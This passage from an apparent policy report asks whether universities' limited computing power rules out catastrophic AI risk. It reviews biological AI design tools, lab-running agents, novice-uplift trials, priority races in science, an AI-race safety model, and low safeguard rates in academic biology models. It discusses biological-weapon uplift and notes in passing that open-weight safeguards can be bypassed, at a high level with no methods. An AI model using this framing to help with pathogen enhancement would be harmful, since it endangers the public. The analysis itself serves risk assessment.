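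Universities can adapt strong open models. The paper *BioTIER* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each tightened the safeguards on a new model because they could not rule out that it would help novices make biological weapons. If the four-month lag applies to biology, universities have probably had open models of similar biological ability since late 2025. It may not apply, because developers can leave hazardous biology out of an open model's training data.

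Users can also bypass an open-weight model's built-in safeguards, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). A university group that publishes an adapted version therefore has no more control over it than the developer had over the original.

It is much less clear how much danger an academic adaptation adds. An attacker can download the same original model and adapt it without a university's help. A university group contributes expertise, such as knowing which data to use and how to check the results. This is harmless in most fields, but in virology it could make a general model noticeably better at the tasks an attacker would find hardest. Publishing the weights would give that improvement to everyone. Nobody seems to have shown publicly that an academic adaptation has done this, or that anyone has used one in an attempted attack.

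### Biological AI models

Computing power is a worse guide to the danger of biological AI models. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, says in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that it is an open question how well computing power predicts what such a model can do. GovAI also points out that chatbots mainly lower the skill needed for misuse, while some biological tools could make deadlier attacks possible. The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, and university partners built Evo 2, one of the largest biological models. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, which took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the threshold. Many useful biological models are far smaller.

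RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have made the most systematic attempt to rate these tools, described in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026). The team searched the scientific literature, asked experts and ran targeted searches, and found 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. It shortlisted 367 with potentially leading capabilities, then chose 57 of those to cover a range of tasks, designs and possible misuses. It gave each of the 57 a composite score, assessing factors such as the tool's capabilities relevant to misuse, its maturity and how easily people could obtain it.

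Thirteen of the 57 tools (23%) were in the highest category, for which the team recommended action, and eight of those 13 were fully open source. Another 15 needed case-by-case follow-up. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* adds that several of the 13 could do things such as predict mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. The hypothetical virology group wants its model to do something close to this.

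Zakaria breaks down the tools by country but not by type of developer, so the share from universities is uncertain. The team found 890 of the 1,131 tools through the literature, which suggests that academics built many of them, although companies publish papers too. Most of the 57 had appeared within 18 months of the research, so the ratings will soon be out of date. RAND is developing a successor, the observatory, which will rate new tools as they emerge and offer developers a calculator for assessing their own.

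The team deliberately chose leading tools, so the 23% does not mean that a quarter of all biological AI models are dangerous. A high score reflects a judgement about potential misuse and does not show that anyone has caused harm with the tool.

The clearest demonstration of what these models can do came from an academic group. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used versions of Evo to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made about 300 of the designs in the lab, and 16 produced working viruses that killed *E. coli*. Such viruses are harmless to people and may one day treat infections. Whether current models could design a virus that infects humans, and make it more dangerous than natural ones, remains conjecture. Such a virus would have to survive an immune system and spread between hosts, and researchers have far less data on what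 makes that possible than on whether a phage kills bacteria in a dish.

### Research agents rented from companies

Researchers can also use the strongest models without holding their weights. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that gave academic and non-profit researchers access to advanced AI or computing in September 2026. AI companies ran six of them, and Anthropic alone had announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific groups. A group that owns only four chips may therefore work every day with a model trained on a company's largest cluster.

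These models increasingly work as agents, which plan a task and carry it out with software tools. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that earlier chatbots could explain how to use a protein-design program, but agents can now run some design workflows themselves. This could let people without training use specialised biological models and let experts test far more designs. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief, treats the combination of agents and design tools as a separate risk.

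Some agents also control laboratory equipment. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that the system still relied heavily on people to configure the laboratory, prepare the chemicals, deal with some equipment failures and interpret some of the results. The demonstrations used only DNA and related molecules, with no cells or animals. Turner concludes that the AutoDNA paper does not show that novices could do dangerous work with such a system.

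A company keeps control of a model it rents out, unlike one it releases openly. It can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, and the frontier laws still apply to it. Exempting universities therefore removes less protection for rented models than for open ones. The protection would be weaker if companies relaxed their refusals for verified scientists. One of the ten programmes in Lavinda's study offers specialised access to life-science organisations. If that access includes fewer refusals, safety will depend more on how the university supervises the people who use it.

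### Laboratory skill as the remaining barrier

Sceptics reply that making a biological weapon takes materials and practical skill that no model provides. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) argues that even well-funded state programmes struggled because much of the necessary know-how is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing and rarely write it down. On this view, a model can supply a design or protocol, but most people who obtain it will still fail to make the weapon.

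The largest public trial of AI help in a laboratory gives the sceptics some support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy. A random half could use the internet and leading chatbots with their safety filters off, while the others had only the internet. The three core tasks were completed by 4 of the 77 people with AI and 5 of the 76 without it.

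The study was too small to rule out a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

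The control group's result also weakens the sceptics' case a little. Five novices completed the core tasks in eight weeks with no teacher and no AI, so the skills are hard but attainable. But they had a fully equipped laboratory with materials in stock, so the trial didn't test how hard it is to obtain equipment and materials.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) attributes part of the failure to the models. It reanalyses one task, DNA assembly, using the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original coding implied that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials and that only 12 of them had then carried out the assembly successfully. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so up to 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded. The paper also reports that models from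 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The 29 may have been more able than the other participants, in which case the 41% overstates how well the rest would have done with better advice.

Some of the same researchers, at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, question whether tacit knowledge is a single barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that an unsupervised beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. Their main disagreement with the sceptics is over this claim, and it is hard to settle in public because the evidence would involve describing those routes.

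AI helps more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of digital tasks relevant to biosecurity. But in a newer trial, the company Reflection asked 20 novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either its own Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither offered material help. The report acknowledges that the sample was small, with one significant outlier, and that the result was not statistically significant. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

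A large improvement in novices' skills might raise the overall risk by less than one would expect, because an attacker still needs the intention, the materials and the luck to avoid discovery. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how the chance of a human-caused outbreak would change if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI multiplied success by five. They predicted that the chance would double.

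These trials all studied novices, so they are a poor guide to what happens inside a university. A biology department already has the trained people, equipment and suppliers that the sceptics say outsiders lack. No published laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest for an untrained outsider who downloads a university's model, and weakest for a member of the university or a trained biologist elsewhere who misuses it. University members and trained biologists are rarely malicious, but they can cause harm by accident. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will lead to more ambitious biological work, more under-resourced laboratories attempting it, and so perhaps more accidents.

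### Which university work the premise covers

The premise that universities lack the means to cause a catastrophe holds for most of what academic AI labs do. Theory, studies of how models work, and models adapted for subjects such as translation or astronomy give nobody a new way to kill people. The premise also holds for general-purpose models trained from scratch, at least until universities have clusters like Empire AI's third phase and are willing to give one project most of the machine. It partly holds for work with AI agents rented from a company, as long as the company keeps its safeguards in place.

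A lack of computing power doesn't rule out catastrophic risk from a university group that trains or adapts a model to predict or design the properties of pathogens or toxins, especially if the group publishes the weights. Nor does it rule out that risk from a laboratory that connects AI agents to equipment for work on dangerous organisms. Nobody has shown that either has brought a catastrophe closer.

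A compute threshold would miss nearly all of these exceptions, because they depend on the subject of the work and on who can obtain the results. There are probably few of them, since the RAND team found more than a thousand tools and put only 13 in its highest category. However, the team scored only 57 of the 367 tools on its shortlist, so the true number is likely to be higher.

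## How competition to publish first affects the quality of research

Some university groups have the means to build something dangerous, so their motives matter. Scientists raced each other long before they had investors, which casts doubt on the premise that the pressure to cut corners on safety comes from having a product to sell. Newton and Leibniz fought over credit for calculus, and Darwin was distraught when Alfred Wallace sent him a manuscript that closely resembled his own unpublished theory of evolution.

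### Credit as a prize

The sociologist Robert Merton explained in 1957 why being first matters so much to scientists. Once a scientist publishes a discovery, anyone can use it without paying, and the only property right the scientist keeps is "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in it (quoted in Hill and Stein, 2025, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*). Recognition then brings grants, promotions and awards.

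Most of the credit for a result is supposed to go to the team that publishes first, like the prize in a contest. One reason, which Partha Dasgupta and Paul David gave in 1994, is that a team that publishes second cannot prove it would have succeeded without reading the first team's paper.

Rewarding scientists for publishing first can help science. Merton thought it encouraged them to work hard on important problems and to share their results quickly. But biologists in Darwin's time added the first describer's name to the name of each species, and Darwin complained that this encouraged "hasty and careless work".

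The article *Prisoner's science* compares the fear of being scooped to a prisoner's dilemma. Two groups close to the same result could agree to publish together and share the credit, but each is tempted to rush to publish first and take all of it.

### Why the most promising projects are the most rushed

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model this idea with two scientists who have each thought of the same possible project. Each first decides how much to invest in starting it, and a larger investment makes a successful start more likely. A scientist who gets started then decides how long to let the project mature before publishing. More time improves its quality, but by less and less. The finished project is worth its potential multiplied by its quality, and whoever publishes first gets a larger share of that value. Neither scientist knows whether the other has started, or when.

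Let *Q*(*m*) be the quality after time *m*, and *Q′*(*m*) the speed at which it is still improving. A scientist without rivals stops when the proportional improvement, *Q′*(*m*) ÷ *Q*(*m*), falls to *d*, the rate at which she discounts future rewards. Competition makes her stop earlier. Suppose a rival has started with probability *g*, at most a time *T* before or after her, and that the loser gets a share *s* of what the winner would get for the same work. The condition that Hill and Stein derive in their appendix then becomes

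*Q′*(*m*) ÷ *Q*(*m*) = *d* + *g*(1 − *s*) ÷ (*T* × [2 − *g*(1 − *s*)]).

The added term represents the risk of losing the race by waiting a little longer. It grows when a rival is more likely, when the loser gets less credit, and when rivals tend to start at about the same time. It is zero if there is no rival or if the two scientists would get equal credit.

The project's potential does not appear in the equation, because a more important project raises the gain from waiting and the loss from being beaten in the same proportion. Potential matters at the earlier stage, when both scientists invest more to enter a promising project. Each is then more likely to face a rival, and so stops work sooner. The model therefore predicts that scientists rush the most important projects and execute them worst.

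In Hill and Stein's model, someone who cared about the knowledge and not about who produced it would let a project mature for as long as a scientist without rivals would. The extra haste caused by competition therefore brings science no benefit in the model.

### A worked example

A simpler case with invented numbers shows how much the loser's share matters. Suppose quality after time *m* is 1 − e^(−*m*), so that a project reaches 63% of its possible quality after one unit of time and 86% after two. Rivals finish at a constant rate of 1, which means that the chance that nobody else has finished by time *m* is e^(−*m*). A scooped team keeps a share *s* of the credit. Its expected credit is

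(1 − e^(−*m*)) × (*s* + (1 − *s*)e^(−*m*)).

For any *s* below one half, this is highest when quality equals 1 ÷ (2 − 2*s*).

| Share of credit a scooped team keeps | Best time to publish | Quality at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.625 |
| 0.41 | 1.88 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 or more | No reason to rush | Close to 1 |

If the winner gets all the credit, researchers do best to publish when their work reaches half its possible quality. The gain from further work always outweighs the risk of losing the race if the loser keeps at least half the credit. The cut-off at one half is specific to this example. In Hill and Stein's model, any gap in credit between first and second place leads researchers to spend somewhat less time on the work.

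More competition lowers the best quality to aim for, much as a smaller share for the loser does. If rivals finish twice as fast and the winner takes everything, that quality drops from 0.50 to 0.33.

### Evidence from protein structures

Hill and Stein tested the predictions in structural biology, where they could measure the quality of a project separately from its importance. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Most of them grow a protein into a crystal, fire X-rays at it and fit a model of the molecule to the resulting pattern. Journals require them to deposit the result in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

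The field is also a good test of the premise about motives, because most of its researchers work at universities or research centres and nobody can patent the structure of a natural protein. A structure can help a company design a drug, but the scientist who solves it mainly gets credit as a reward.

Hill and Stein began with 128,876 structures that scientists had solved with X-rays by 2018. They kept only the first structure of each protein and only papers about a single structure, and after some smaller exclusions they had 20,434. They measured quality in three ways:

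- *Resolution* is the finest detail that the X-ray data can show.
- *R-free* is how badly the model fits the tenth or so of the data that the scientist set aside while building it.
- *Ramachandran outliers* are parts of the protein's backbone with implausible angles, which are usually mistakes.

The archive calculates or checks all three, so authors cannot flatter their own work. Hill and Stein combined them into one index.

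They estimated a project's potential from facts that scientists could have known before starting, such as the type of protein, its source organism and the number of earlier papers about it. A statistical model used these facts to predict how often other scientists would cite the resulting paper. The predictions were rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in citations. They measured the time spent maturing a project from the date of the X-ray experiment to the date of the deposit. This leaves out growing the crystal, which can take longest.

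The main comparison is between projects at the 90th and 10th percentiles of potential. Excluding a set of publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first, about 6% of the less promising projects ended in a race to publish first, and the rate was nearly four percentage points higher for the more promising ones. Scientists finished the more promising projects about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those projects was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

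Hill and Stein checked whether quality was lower for important proteins because they are harder to solve. Controlling for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the effect by only a tenth. They also compared projects by the same senior scientist, in case careless people were drawn to fashionable proteins. The drop in quality was then about a quarter smaller, though the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

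However, structures that were actually involved in a race were only 0.02 standard deviations lower in quality than the others, a statistically insignificant difference. Hill and Stein attribute this to their measure, which detects only races in which both teams had nearly finished, whereas scientists respond to the rivals they fear. They therefore also compared structures of human proteins with those of other organisms' proteins, since human proteins attract more competition because of medical interest. The human protein structures were about 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. This supports their explanation if human proteins differ from the rest only in how much competition they attract, which is hard to prove.

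### Scientists who cared less about being first

The best evidence that competition causes the drop in quality comes from structural genomics consortia, publicly funded groups whose task was to solve a wide variety of proteins so that later structures would be easier to work out. They published papers on only 19% of their structures in the sample, compared with 83% for other scientists. If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for both groups.

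Ordinary groups and the consortia did work of similar quality on the least promising proteins. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of potential, quality fell by about 0.65 standard deviations among ordinary groups and by about 0.26 among the consortia. The difference, roughly 0.4 standard deviations, is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. The consortia also spent slightly longer on more promising proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them.

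Hill and Stein regard 0.4 as conservative because the consortia may also have cared a little about publishing first, in which case competition caused some of their own decline too. However, nobody assigned scientists to the groups at random. The consortia had larger teams and chose simpler proteins on average, and controls for size may not capture every difference between the important proteins they chose and those other groups chose.

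The comparison weakens the premise about motives, because most scientists in both sets had no product to sell. The consortia did better work on important proteins, apparently because their success did not depend on publishing first. A law that exempts universities as institutions would treat a consortium and an ordinary university group alike.

Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971 on re-solving structures to improve them, or between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion at their preferred cost of $120,000 a structure. The $2.3 billion figure includes only repeats that fully improved on the original, while the $6.6 billion figure includes every repeat. The lower figure is more convincing, though some of those repeats would probably have happened anyway as methods improved. The repeats closed about three quarters of the gap in quality,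 but the best version of a structure appeared on average about four years after the first.

### What losing a race costs

How much scientists should hurry depends on what they lose by coming second. *Scooped!*, by Hill and Stein, measures this loss using 1,611 races from 1999 to 2017. In each race, the losing team had already deposited its protein structure, which others could not yet see, when the winning team's structure became public.

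In one of these races, a team at Leiden University did its X-ray experiment in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure a week before the Leiden team and made it public two months earlier. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a less prominent journal and received 39.

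On average, scooped teams' papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners' papers, or about 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Scooped scientists also received 20% fewer citations for their later work, and novices 34% fewer. These losses are substantial, but winners fall well short of taking everything. The winner's advantage also depended on reputation. When a little-known team beat a well-known one, it received only 46% of the citations.

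Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. The biologists expected much worse outcomes than those recorded in the archive. The table compares their average answers with the archive data, both for all races and for the races most like the imagined scenario.

| | All projects or races | Most similar cases | Scientists' expectation |
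|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance that a scooped team still publishes | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Citations lost by a scooped team | 21% | 14% | 59% |

Only 9% of the scientists whom Hill and Stein contacted replied, and those who worried most about being scooped may have been more likely to reply. The archive data may also underestimate the harm of being scooped earlier in a project. Teams that learned they had been scooped before they deposited a structure, but carried on, received 28% fewer citations than the winners and took well over a year longer to finish than teams that were scooped late.

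In the worked example's terms, a scooped team keeps about 0.79 of the credit, but scientists expect it to keep only about 0.41. A team that expected to keep 0.79 would have no reason to rush, while one that expected 0.41 would stop at 85% of the possible quality. In Hill and Stein's own equation, if a rival has certainly started, the expected penalty adds more than three times as much pressure to publish as the measured one. Scientists act on the penalty they expect, so part of the rush may come from overestimating it, which better information could reduce.

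### Experiments on priority rewards

Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists, because archival data cannot show what the same scientist would have done without a rival. Some participants read that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same project they were asked to imagine, and others that this was very unlikely. The first group said they would submit a paper after 11 months, and the second after 17. The survey also covered six checks, such as repeating the main experiments or reviewing the code. A likely rival lowered the average score on these by only 3.4%, though the effect was somewhat larger for extra experiments.

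So the scientists expected to save a lot of time while skipping few checks. Perhaps they would have worked longer hours or limited the scope of the paper. They may also have been reluctant to admit that they would be careless. Hill and Stein put the same questions to scientists in nine other fields, which ranged from ecology to optics but did not include computer science. Competition again reduced the time they said they would take in every field, and the number of checks in almost every field.

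Tiokhin and Derex (2019) tested actual behaviour under simpler conditions. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, they asked university students to guess whether a grid of 25 hidden tiles was mostly yellow or mostly blue. Before guessing, students could uncover tiles at a rate of one per second. Some earned money for every correct guess, while others earned nothing if a competitor had already guessed correctly. Students with a competitor uncovered fewer tiles and made more mistakes.

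In another version, students had to solve a sum before they could uncover each tile, so they could gather information faster by working harder. Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that competition made students work harder. The guessing game leaves out most of what scientists do, as well as the reputation they risk by being wrong, but it shows that a prize for the first correct answer can be enough to make people settle for less evidence.

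*Competition for priority harms the reliability of science but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) extends this result to a whole population of scientists, using a computer simulation. In the simulation, rewarding scientists for publishing first favoured those who collected smaller samples. Giving scooped papers more credit reduced this effect, and the journals *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have tried to do this by agreeing to consider such papers. Making each new study take more work to start also reduced the effect, because it made a rapid series of small studies less attractive.

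Structural biologists once had a custom that limited races to publish. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left it to finish the work. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

### From quality to safety

None of these findings measures safety. The Protein Data Bank records neither precautions nor accidents, and none of the six checks in the survey concerned harm to other people. The findings also come mainly from one unusually secretive field in which most questions have a single right answer. Hill and Stein expect similar results where scientists agree on which problems are important, lose a lot by coming second, and can improve quality through steady work. AI conferences may differ in each of these respects.

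There is good reason to think competition would affect safety more than quality. Repeating an experiment delays a paper but also improves it, whereas the hypothetical virology group would only delay its paper by testing its model for misuse. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists care only about credit, so none would take a precaution that delayed a paper without improving it.

In the worked example, if the unit of time is a year and the winner takes everything, a five-week misuse test just before publication reduces the group's expected credit by almost 10%. If scooped teams keep 0.41 of the credit, as scientists expect, the reduction is less than 2%. The second figure is low partly because a group that works for so long has probably lost the race already. A group that knew its rival was only days from publishing would expect to lose much more credit by running the test.

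There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect on safety. Real scientists care about more than credit, and many would refuse to endanger people for the sake of a paper. Some precautions are compulsory, and a serious accident can end a career. Checks fell only slightly in Hill and Stein's survey, which suggests that scientists under pressure first look for other ways to save time.

Safety errors can also be harder to correct than quality errors. Other scientists eventually replaced many of the poor protein structures, at a cost of billions of dollars, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied its weights. Even if competition led to fewer safety errors than quality errors, each safety error could matter far more.

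### A model of races to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies safety directly, though only in theory. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

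A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *E*, where *E* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 is equally happy whoever wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams, whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *K*, and none knows its own capability or anyone else's. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *K*, and winning is worth *E* times the safety level more than losing. But if the team would have won anyway, which has a chance of 1 in *n*, the cut only adds danger. The two effects balance when

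safety = *K* ÷ (*E* × *n*),

or at full safety if the result is above 1. More teams and more enmity make a disaster likelier. A large *K* makes it less likely, because capability then decides the race and cutting safety gains little.

None of these assumptions requires profit. Armstrong and colleagues describe a successful project as "profitable", but the calculation only requires that teams would rather win the prize than see a rival win it. They say the model can apply to other races where finishing first brings a large advantage. Whether teams can gain speed by cutting safety depends on the technology and not on who pays for it. Money can change the numbers in the model by making the prize larger, raising capability and bringing in more teams.

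For a team that cares only about credit, enmity is the share of credit it loses by coming second, which would be about 0.21 using the penalty Hill and Stein measured and 0.59 using the penalty scientists expect. With five teams and *K* set at 1, the chance of disaster would be about 5% in the first case and 66% in the second. The number of teams and the value of *K* are invented, so these figures are not forecasts, and if *K* were 3 there would be no danger in either case. In this model, a race for credit can be dangerous, depending on how much the teams fear losing and how much time they save by being careless.

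The model also assumes that the first AI will be extremely powerful, which is not true of most university projects. It may be too optimistic about universities, however, because it assumes that a disaster costs the winning team everything it hoped to gain, which gives every team some reason to be careful. A university group that publishes an AI model's weights gets credit immediately, while a stranger might misuse the model years later and the harm might never be traced to the group. A company can escape the consequences in the same way, but if it is large enough for the state laws to apply, it faces fines for neglecting its safety duties even when no disaster follows. New York exempts universities from those fines.

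## Publication pressure and safety precautions in AI research

Academic AI research is crowded, moves quickly and rewards novelty, so researchers have good reason to fear being scooped. Any effect of that fear on safety is much harder to establish, because almost nobody records which precautions academic groups take before they publish.

### How AI researchers win credit

AI researchers compete mainly for places at a few large conferences with fixed deadlines, whereas journals in most sciences accept papers all year. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, calls the tempo aggressive and unlike that of other computational sciences. Some AI groups that pool their computers set priorities by the conference calendar.

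A group that misses a deadline can lose far more time than the delay that caused it. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, closed submissions for 2026 on 6 May and scheduled its decisions for 24 September. In *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) observe that AI research often stays current for less than seven months, and that a rejected paper may no longer be novel enough for the next conference. If the hypothetical virology group needed five weeks for its misuse test and missed the May deadline as a result, it would have to wait for another conference, and its rival might well publish first.

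NeurIPS received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). It accepted 5,290 of the 2025 papers, about a quarter. ICML, another leading conference, has grown even faster. It received 12,107 submissions in 2025, according to Wikipedia's article *International Conference on Machine Learning*, and 24,661 in 2026, of which it accepted 6,552 (ICML, 2026).

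These totals exaggerate the amount of new research, because authors often send rejected papers to the next conference, where they are counted again. ICML's acceptance rate has barely changed, but each group now has many more potential rivals working on the same idea.

Generative AI adds to the number of papers by making them quicker to produce. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by ICML's chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, criticizes "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme, and says that AI tools make the problem worse. Researchers could use the time they save for safety tests, but at least some seem to use it to write more papers.

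Chen and colleagues calculate that AI faculty each publish more than 4.5 papers a year, double the rate of a decade ago and more than twice the rate in other areas of computer science. Because this figure counts papers per professor, it would also rise if each professor supervised more students. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) points out that researchers can lengthen their publication lists without lowering the quality of their work, for instance by joining more collaborations. The number of papers doesn't by itself show that researchers take less care over each one.

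### Preprints, benchmarks and released models

For *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on AI or human-computer interaction, nearly all of them at universities. Thirteen described a culture of producing research quickly. One doctoral student recalled two very similar papers appearing online two days apart. Another said that researchers could once spend a year on a good problem but now had to look for easy results, and "either choose to give them up or do it fast".

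The interviewees protected themselves from being scooped mainly by posting preprints, which are papers put online before peer review. Preprints are dated, so researchers can show they were first without the long wait for a conference's decision. But this also means that they race to upload their papers, which gives them an earlier deadline. Conferences have their own ethics checks, but a group that releases its model with a preprint has usually done so before any reviewer sees the work.

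Reviewers may not have much time to look for dangers. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) estimates that the field's output doubles every two to three years, and describes reviewers who face dozens of submissions per cycle and give each one less attention.

Researchers also win credit by beating earlier models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) found that this pressure varies by field. All three language-processing researchers interviewed said reviewers expect comparisons with the best existing models, and one described being asked why they had not used larger models than a university could afford. Researchers in human-computer interaction reported no such expectation, and those in privacy and computer systems said their fields judge work mainly by its theoretical guarantees.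 Three people are too few to represent a whole field, but the contrast is plausible. It also matches a condition that Hill and Stein set for their results on protein structures, which is that researchers agree on which results are important, since a shared benchmark helps create that agreement.

Publishing code and weights also earns researchers credit, because others can then build on the model and cite it. One of Epoch AI's criteria for selecting notable biology models is more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like. A group may therefore get the most recognition from the release that is hardest to withdraw.

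### Surveys of AI researchers

No large survey of AI researchers seems to have measured how much they fear being scooped or whether deadlines make them drop precautions. Hill and Stein's survey left out computer science.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers so far. It covers 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. The published results include nothing on deadlines or competition for credit. When asked what worried them most about AI, only 1.6% of respondents named the speed of development, and they mostly seem to have meant the industry's speed.

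Two thirds of the researchers surveyed agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for those systems' real-world effects. But nearly a quarter of the written answers were about users misusing AI, overusing it or using it uncritically. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence that researchers take responsibility for their research but leave responsibility for its uses to society. A researcher with that view might skip a misuse test even without competitors, so a missing precaution is not in itself evidence of competitive pressure.

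According to InPublishing, 68% of respondents to the survey announced in *Elsevier’s global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* (2025) said they felt more pressure to publish than two or three years earlier. Only 45% said they had enough time for research. The survey, by the scientific publisher Elsevier, covered all disciplines, so it is only loosely relevant to AI research.

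### Safeguards in biological AI models

The best evidence on precautions comes from biology. In 2025 Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, described an Epoch AI dataset of more than 360 biological AI models. They looked for four kinds of safeguard:

- removing hazardous data before training
- evaluating the model's risks
- making the model refuse dangerous requests
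- limiting who can use it

Fewer than 3% of the models had any of these precautions. The most capable models tended to have more of them, but the announcement does not give separate figures for universities and companies.

A larger follow-up, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. It includes frontier language models, the general chatbots that large companies build, because people can also use them for biology. Only 3.2% of the models had a documented safeguard, and more than half of those were frontier language models. The counts below are estimated from the published percentages, so they may be off by one or two.

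| Documented precaution | Frontier language models (about 22) | All other models (about 1,174) |
|---|---|---|
| Any safeguard | 21 (95%) | 17 (1.4%) |
| Risk assessment before release | 18 (about 80%) | 12 (1%) |
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | 19 (about 85%) | 9 (under 1%) |

Epoch AI reports that universities produced the vast majority of the models, followed by research institutes and companies. It gives no exact share, and it knows the developer's type of institution for only about 72% of the models. It also doesn't publish the rate of safeguards among academic models, but that rate must be very low. If universities built 70% of the biology-specific models, a cautious reading of "vast majority", they built about 820. Even if all 17 biology-specific models with safeguards were academic, only about 2% of the academic ones would have safeguards.

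The low rate may have causes other than carelessness. Many of the tools, such as a model that predicts whether a drug will bind to its target, probably need no safeguard. Some groups may have taken precautions without describing them in the paper. The method is also more likely to miss safeguards than to report ones that don't exist, because an AI system read most of the papers. Epoch AI's staff checked every entry for which it reported a safeguard, but did not check most of the others by hand.

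Epoch AI's definition of a safeguard was strict, which was reasonable. It told the AI system to ignore statements that a model's benefits outweigh its risks unless the developers had also done something about the risks. It had the system record separately whether a paper acknowledged that someone could misuse the model. The number of papers that acknowledge this risk but describe no precaution would be the closest thing to a count of how often developers cut corners on safety. Epoch AI has not published that number, although it offers the underlying data to researchers with a legitimate reason to see it.

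Even that count would be hard to interpret without knowing what the models can do. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* says the field still lacks basic measurements of the models' abilities and of which interventions would matter. RAND's index is a start. Most of the tools in its highest category were fully open source, so anyone could obtain them.

There seem to be no comparable figures outside biology. Nobody has published a count of how often academic groups assess a model's risks before releasing it, or how often they first warn the people a release may affect, such as a company whose product has a weakness the research exposes.

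### Precautions that academic groups have taken

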